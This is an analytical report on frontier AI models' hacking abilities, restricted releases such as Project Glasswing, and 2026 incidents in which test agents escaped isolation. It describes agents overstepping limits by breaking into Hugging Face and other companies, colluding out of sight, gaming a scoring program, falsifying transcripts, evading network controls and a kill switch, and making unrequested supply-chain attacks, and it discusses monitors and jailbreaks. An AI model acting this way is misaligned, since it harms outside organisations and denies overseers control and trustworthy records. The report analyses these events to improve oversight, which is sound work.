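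The study demonstrates a method more than it establishes anything about the four models. With only 39 requests, chance alone could move GPT-4o's compliance rate by about 15 percentage points either way. Its gap from the others is too large to be chance, but the small differences among the other three could be. The researchers also asked the questions directly, so they did not learn how well the models would resist a serious attack. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their summary of the paper, acknowledges that the cutoffs of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance were arbitrary. If the knowledge cutoff were 80 percent, none of the four would count as dangerous.

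Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what companies published at the time. OpenAI reported both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version without explaining how often it refused, and Google reported only results for the safeguarded Gemini 1.5. Meta gave one sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model. Outside testers, including AISI, mostly worked with the safeguarded versions.

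One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model currently has no dangerous capability or that it reliably refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers still need both results for planning, since safeguards can fail and the next model may be more dangerous. The reply is convincing for a flagged model, because the developer has to know how much the model would help an attacker before deciding how strong the safeguards must be. Bowen and colleagues also accept that a company that creates a version without safeguards only for testing has one more dangerous file to protect.

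Companies could not meet the proposal's aim just by running the same capability test on both versions. OpenAI has since abandoned that approach as flawed. Bowen and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and asked companies to report both how often the model refuses and how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards largely follow the paper's recommendations. The GPT-6.2 card has chapters on the models' dangerous capabilities and a separate one on safeguards, and SecureBio's report adds an outside test of one model with different safeguard layers removed. But OpenAI was already the most open of the surveyed companies in 2025, so its cards are weak evidence of industry-wide change. Outside testers have clearly gained access. In December 2026, AISI published a test of two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled, which would have been unusual when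 Bowen and colleagues wrote.

### Whether the effort is enough

The rise from minutes to hours shows that safeguards can improve quickly when companies invest in them. Whether seven hours is enough depends on how much time an attacker has. Karnofsky's hypothetical attacker has six months, or about 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week, and seven hours is less than 1 percent of that. If a beginner took 50 times as long as AISI's experts, he would need 350 hours, about a third of his time. But he might give up, or the developer might notice him and close his account, long before then.

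An attacker may not have to find the jailbreak himself. The first person to find one does nearly all the work, and if that person shares it, others can simply copy it. The risk then depends more on how long the jailbreak works before the developer repairs it than on how long it took to find. A model that takes seven hours to break but is repaired within a day could be safer than one that takes 20 hours to break and stays vulnerable for a month. Estimating harm from these times requires further assumptions about who the attackers are and how many there are.

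Safeguards also need to take more effort to break as models improve. In AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had to break into a simulated company network with strong defences. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so a real company could be harder to attack. Even so, if the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both took six hours to break, GPT-6.2 Astra would still pose more risk, because an attacker would gain much more from it.

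## Withholding a model or limiting who may use it

Safeguards on a public model have to hold up against anyone who can open an account. If a developer doubts that they will, it can give the model only to users it has checked. Fewer people can then misuse the model, and a bank or software company has more to lose by breaking the rules than an anonymous account holder does.

Restricting access to a model also gives defenders time to prepare. This is most useful in cybersecurity, where they can use the same model to repair flaws before attackers get it. A delay of a few months helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare.

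Partial repairs can leave a system surprisingly exposed. Suppose a hospital's network contains ten serious flaws and its suppliers repair each one with a probability of 90 percent. If the repairs are independent, the chance that all ten flaws are gone is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

About two times in three, an attacker still has a way in, although he has to search harder for it.

### What the tests of Claude Mythos Preview found

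Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026 and announced it on April 7. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model could find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working attacks with very little human help.

Standard tests had become too easy to measure this ability. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6.

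Anthropic learned more by testing Mythos Preview on the Firefox browser. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of Firefox and asked it to build an attack that could run code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos Preview did this reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, so the high success rate overstates how many different attacks it could build. But it still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs, and it exploited four different bugs in all. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these attacks alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's machine.

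Outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It was the first model to complete the attack. It failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, though their simulated networks had no active defenders.

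Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to build attacks than about its ability to find flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack, and that this was one of the company's main reasons for limiting the release.

Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, and it judges that catastrophic risks remained low. Worrying test results therefore led to a strong response without a formal flag. This is good evidence that testing can change what a company does, but not that a threshold can force a company to act.

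### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

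The company relied more on choosing trustworthy users than on filtering their requests. Its classifiers were used to detect prohibited activity, such as writing a computer worm, and work that could serve attack or defence, such as building an exploit. This activity was logged but not blocked, because security teams need to do much of the same work as attackers. If someone had gained a partner's access, their hacking requests would therefore have been monitored but not blocked.

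Outsiders gained access to the model on the day it was announced. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web, members of a private Discord group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. The group still had access two weeks later. It got the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to a Tech Brew (2026) headline.

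The group reportedly did not use Mythos Preview for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems. But a criminal who had guessed the same address could have done much worse. It is unclear from public accounts whether Anthropic's monitoring had detected the group before Bloomberg asked about it.

Every new partner adds another place where access can leak. If each partner has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak among n partners is

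1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The risk is about 39 percent with 50 partners and 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent rate is invented, but the risk grows with the number of partners at any realistic rate.

#### The White House's objection

In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes concerns about security and computing power. According to The Decoder, officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and feared that more users would limit the government's access to the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

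The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that the White House and Anthropic had only recently begun to repair their relationship after Anthropic refused to let the military use its software without conditions. The security concern was a reason to keep the group small, while the concern about computing power was about who should be served first and would have applied even if every new partner had been fully trustworthy.

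On June 2, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but it does not explain how they settled the objection. The new group included organisations in power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

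### From finding flaws to repairing them

Project Glasswing shows that models can find flaws much faster than people repair them. A flaw remains just as dangerous until someone repairs it, and in April, Anthropic wrote that over 99 percent of the flaws it had found did not yet have a patch.

Anthropic has since published running totals for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The May figures for reports and patches come from a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

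| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models, so the comparison is rough. Still, repairs clearly lag far behind reports.

Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about a flaw. Six outside security firms check the model's findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after this review. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without this outside review. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports across both groups.

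As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had reported, about 14 percent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) gave three explanations. Maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public, and much of that time remained. Anthropic was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released unannounced. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down.

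The 90-day window explains much less of the gap by November, because it had closed in August for all 1,596 reports Anthropic had made by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 would still have no patch. Some of the 967 may not need one, because Anthropic later removed a number of duplicates and withdrawn reports from its totals. But many of the 629 patches must have been for later reports, so the backlog of old flaws could be larger than 967.

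This backlog is itself a risk, because Anthropic, the security firms and the maintainers now hold details of thousands of unpatched flaws. Anyone who stole those details would not need Mythos Preview to find the flaws.

#### Faster repairs in companies' own software

Companies don't have to persuade a busy volunteer to repair their own software, and they seem to repair it much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

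Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Anthropic did not publish how many they had repaired. The open-source figures may therefore understate how useful Project Glasswing was. They are still the best available measure of repairs to software that many organisations share but whose maintenance is underfunded.

#### The dispute over the numbers

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lets outsiders follow individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 possible flaws to its total.

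The counts of 217 and 629 may differ because Anthropic hides most details in the ledger until a flaw's disclosure period ends, but the company has not explained the difference. Both counts give low repair rates, about 4 and 12 percent of the 5,087 reports.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2 percent.

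These figures measure different things. The 94.2 percent covers findings that a security firm has reviewed, including duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Most reports now go to maintainers without this review. In October, Anthropic also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them. This gets reports out faster, but maintainers, who already had too little time for repairs, now have to do the checking.

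A patch doesn't always mean that Project Glasswing made anyone safer. In June, VulnCheck found several cases where maintainers appeared to have patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's dashboard is meant to count only patches released after a report, but someone else might have found some of those flaws anyway.

Users also have to install the patch. Attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then target anyone who hasn't updated, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. Publishing a patch can therefore temporarily increase the risk to people who are slow to install it.

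Garrity also doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. He traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. But it is also consistent with the restriction having worked, since Anthropic reported the flaws privately and most attackers did not have the model.

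### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the 18-day suspension

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that to its knowledge nobody else had either. About a week later, it released such a model for general use as Claude Fable 5. It also offered the same underlying model, with different safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the more powerful of the two.

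Anthropic hid some of Fable 5's limits from users, then withdrew those limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). A hidden limit can help against attackers, who don't know whether a bad answer is deliberate and so can't easily tell whether a jailbreak has worked. But legitimate users don't know either, and they may rely on an answer the developer has deliberately made worse.

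The US government's order of June 12 was an export control, a rule about which foreigners may receive a technology. It barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, even inside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026), a software company's summary of Anthropic's statement, adds that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

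A jailbreak of Fable 5 by Amazon's researchers appears to have prompted the order. Anthropic said nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The government did not publish its full technical grounds when it issued the order. Outsiders could see that it considered the safeguards inadequate but could not check whether it had found a serious weakness or overreacted to a minor one.

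Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American attacker as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using the model with the same weakness. The order also cut off any security team that used Mythos 5 for defence. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

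Anthropic later replaced its list of partners with a system that security professionals can apply to join. Since October, its Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access, all with weaker filters than the public gets, and Glasswing's members move into one of them. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November version of Mythos was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its sandbox in controlled tests.

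### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with some of its abilities restricted. It began giving the model to selected organisations on September 3, after the precautionary flag of August 7 and the Critical finding of September 1. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

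This approach gives ordinary users the benefits of a new model much sooner. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't have to wait until it is safe to release a tool that can attack hardened computer systems. But the public version still contains the dangerous ability, and only its safeguards keep users from reaching it. If the developer withholds a model entirely, members of the public can't jailbreak it unless they gain access to it, as the Discord group did.

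OpenAI's restriction also gave defenders only 27 days between its first warning and the start of the release, compared with about two months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. At the pace of open-source repairs under Project Glasswing, neither period would have been long enough to fix most of the flaws such a model could find. The short delay for Astra is defensible only if its public safeguards are strong.

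AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In September it reported that the model had carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on in order to reach them too, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked the model to do this, and its targets were outside its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

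AISI's 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often the released version would do this. That version's classifiers might recognise and stop such an attack, but the figure doesn't measure how often they would. If they look mainly for harmful requests, they might do worse here than against ordinary misuse, because the user's request was acceptable and the harm came from the method the model chose. Later changes to the model could also have raised or lowered the rate.

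The increase from 6.3 percent could come partly from Astra being more capable than its predecessor, so it does not prove that Astra was more willing to exceed its instructions. A model that lacks the skill for a supply-chain attack can't complete one, even if it tries. To separate ability from willingness, testers would need to count failed attempts as well as completed attacks.

The result is probably most relevant to the users OpenAI trusts most, because they get the model with fewer cyber restrictions, which is closer to the version AISI tested. Checking these users' identity and intentions does not protect them from an attack they did not ask for.

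### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of similar behaviour, not a new capability flag. In alignment tests, the model did not reliably stay within its instructions.

Limiting access to approved users helps keep out people with bad intentions, but it would have done little about this problem, because a model that goes beyond its instructions can cause damage even when its user means well. An approved security team could be at greater risk than an ordinary user, because it is likely to give the model more powerful tools and access to more sensitive systems.

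A Critical flag led to safeguards and limits on use for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but bad results in alignment tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. GPT-6.1 Astra's hacking ability may have mattered indirectly, because a model that ignores its limits is more dangerous if it is also very good at hacking.

### Is restriction marketing?

Calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to advertise it. Garrity wondered whether Project Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign, because Anthropic initially offered so little evidence. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

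Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret. It tries to make its claims checkable later by publishing a "hash" of some findings, a short code computed from the full description. When the company publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding since it published the hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious. By November, the ledger of hashes covered only 7,349 of the 37,966 possible flaws.

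Results from outside Anthropic are better evidence that the danger was real. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks, and Mozilla had 271 flaws to fix. The restriction cost Anthropic sales to the general public, although the company planned to charge its partners once their free credits ran out. The restriction may well have been good publicity, but that doesn't make it a bad safety measure. The low repair rate is a more serious criticism because it casts doubt on how much the restriction improved safety.

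### Who decides, and who goes without

Restricted access gives the developer a great deal of power. Anthropic chose which companies could use one of the best tools available for securing their products, and many of those companies were among the largest in the world. A smaller competitor might have had to wait while its rivals repaired their software. The White House then tried to influence the choice of companies, partly to protect its own access.

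A general release would end this favouritism but also give the tool to criminals. A fairer way to restrict a model is to publish the conditions for access and let anyone who meets them apply. Anthropic moved in this direction with its verification programme in October. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. That would take some of these decisions away from a company that profits from them.

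The objection that restricting a model denies it to defenders is harder to answer. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Around 200 organisations were then in Project Glasswing or about to join it. The others could use publicly available models, which could already find many flaws but missed the most sophisticated ones.

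Judging by the repair figures, the restriction probably hurts companies with their own software and engineers most, because they could act on what they found. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have more reports than they can handle, and giving thousands more people a tool for finding flaws could make that worse. Admitting more companies that can make their own repairs would probably do more for security than producing more reports for volunteers. Money and staff for open-source repairs would help more than wider access to the model.

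## Flagged models in testing and internal use

Limits on who may use a model take effect when the developer first gives outsiders access, but the developer's own staff have it much earlier. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, about four months before the public got a comparable model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model rated Critical, but most of its requirements for a model rated High begin at release.

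Testing is especially risky because it happens before a flag can trigger extra protection. To find out how well a model can hack, testers switch off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack something. If the model turns out to be dangerous, testers have already run its most dangerous version without that protection.

Employees also use unreleased models for real work, often giving them access to the company's code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes several risks from this. A malicious employee could misuse a model without safeguards, an outsider could steal it, or the model could quietly spoil the research it is helping with.

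In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The company withdrew staff access to the model, built a monitor that can pause a long working session, and then restored access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI already knew about these cases, so the replay is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. According to Transformer, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the GitHub posting.

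### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a test of OpenAI models' hacking ability led to a real intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test with the safeguards against hacking switched off, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work on tasks. It meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could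 fool it.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access to a group of connected computers, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm, but it affected a company that was not part of the test.

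A rule that applies at release would not have prevented this, because most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, which OpenAI says would have identified the activity as unsafe. Testers have to turn off safeguards that block hacking during a capability test, but they can leave on a monitor that only alerts a person, because it doesn't change the score.

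#### The warnings before it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw some of them exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop the test.

On July 5, after an internal service failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began containing it on July 20, which was 23 days after the June alert.

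Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know in early July how much the agents were communicating. A more sensitive monitoring tool would not have fixed the problem in June, because the tool did raise an alert and the people who received it let the test continue.

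The incident also raises doubts about the records that testers rely on. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. If agents can alter the record of a test, a developer can't use that record alone to judge what they did or whether a high score was genuine.

### Intrusions during other companies' tests

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar intrusions over the next two months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them:

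| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | What happened during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Claude broke into three organisations |
| Meta | August 5 | Muse broke into another company |
| Google | September 18 | Gemini had broken into three companies in May |

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. If each intrusion came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. This is low, but a developer that ran that many tests every three months would cause intrusions at about 12 organisations a year. Google disclosed its cases only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, so there may be others that companies have not found or made public.

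Meta's intrusion happened while an outside security firm, Irregular, was testing the model. Meta blamed a configuration mistake that gave the model internet access. Independent testing may be more objective, but the outside tester then needs secure facilities too.

Anthropic responded by pausing some of its training. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

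### What OpenAI paused, and why

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

On August 7, OpenAI flagged Astra as a precaution and paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This pause followed from a capability flag, since Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI was developing the new rules because of that attack, and the flag determined which model had to meet the strictest of them.

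On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It cited the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research as reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how long the pause would have been for only one of them.

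The widest pause, which began on September 20, was a response to a security incident rather than a new capability flag. An agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network limits and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

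| Start or announcement | What OpenAI paused | Reason | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Research use of leading models that could execute code or reach the internet | Incident | Case by case |
| August 7 | Astra work below the new security standard | Flag | Case by case; much of it was still paused on August 18 |
| Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Both | After two weeks |
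| Announced August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | August 28 |
| September 20 | Training and testing of the most capable models | Incident | October 1 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the August 28 date. The company has ended all its general pauses in training, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than seven weeks after the last pause. Anthropic's separate delay in training its next model is due to last until at least January 2027.

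Only the Astra pause came mainly from a flag. The incidents had a broader effect because they exposed weaknesses in systems that many models shared, while a flag applies to one model. This favours reporting incidents, but an incident can do harm before the weakness is found, and in July some of that harm fell on another company.

### Whether the August repairs worked

The September event tested the protections OpenAI had described a month earlier, which included stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a rule for urgent alerts. Under that rule, staff were expected to pause the work if the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

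The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of the timing. The monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that.

Detection had improved. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to Hugging Face. The known result in September was also much milder, since the agent questioned a chatbot and did not break into a company. But this is only one escape that OpenAI noticed, and there may be others it missed.

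The isolation was less effective. OpenAI had designed its August controls so that breaking into one part of the system would not be enough to reach the internet, but in September a configuration error gave the agent limited internet access. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

The clearest failure was the delay in stopping the work. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff missed the limit by about two hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch also failed, which could explain some of the delay. As in June, the agent kept running after OpenAI had a warning, though this time for hours instead of weeks.

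### The requirements OpenAI published in November

On November 18, OpenAI described what it requires of its most capable models at three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet during training | Several layers of isolation; monitoring of all activity; an automatic stop if the model reaches the internet |
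| Use by staff | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily it can be monitored; the same misuse classifiers as the public version; monitoring of all activity |
| Release | Outside users and their systems | Further safety tests; a review of alerts from staff use; outside testing of the most capable models; investigation of misuse after release |

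These requirements depend less on flags than the framework does, because OpenAI applies the research controls to all its leading models, whether or not a test has placed one above a threshold. This deals with the timing problem in testing, since the controls are already in place when testers switch off the misuse safeguards.

OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls at the research stage, according to 日本時事新聞. The models have not finished safety training, researchers sometimes run them at a larger scale than any product does, and training produces huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually. In one case, the company had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematics problem.

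OpenAI continually tests its isolation barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get past them. This may find weaknesses that human testers would miss, but it depends on the models performing as well as they can. OpenAI does not claim that the barriers are impossible to breach.

A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. It works on the computers that run the model, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each experiment. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

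The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide to act. The total time that an agent stays active is

T = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop.

On September 20, detection took at most 15 minutes and the other two steps took about two and a half hours. The new automatic stop doesn't need a staff decision when the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If detection took 15 minutes again and the stop took 35 seconds, the agent would be active for less than 16 minutes. Staff still have to decide how to respond to behaviour that does not trigger the automatic stop, such as an agent misusing a system it is allowed to enter, and that decision was the slow step in June.

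Staff use is harder to secure, because a model needs access to company systems to be useful. OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour at this stage, although it says that alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm during research. The monitors look especially for models that send confidential information out of the company.

Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This gives testers time to find a problem before the model can influence its successors. But 14 days would have been too short for some of the problems at OpenAI, where the first signs appeared in May and the company did not understand their importance until July.

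### What the protections cost

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If the monitored activity needs 100 units of computing, the monitors need another 20, or about 17 percent of the total. Their share of a whole cluster would be smaller still if it also ran unmonitored work.

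The company also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its work to more secure systems, and says that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows its releases. It has not published a figure for either. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. Anthropic had made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. But OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, and the company has not shown that it lost customers or its technical position as a result.

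### What outsiders have been able to check

METR's investigation is the best independent evidence about the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a large collection of the agents' messages. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

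OpenAI set the scope of the work and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and that those agents were often unreliable. The totals of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore estimates, but there is strong evidence that a large group took part.

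OpenAI's fixes received much less scrutiny. METR's review did not cover the planned fixes, OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that METR examined a short period, mainly July 7 to 13. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI and so was not an independent investigator. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since argued that a full inquiry should examine whether a developer's fixes address the causes, and that this could take weeks or months.

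The outside assessors that OpenAI gave access to in November could fill part of this gap. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether existing safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes four assessments, none of which tests the network barriers that failed in July and September.

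The assessors' access to staff is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. HeadTopics' repost of the NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, includes OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These limits matter for judging the repairs because the June failure was a decision by staff, which would be hard to understand from technical records alone.

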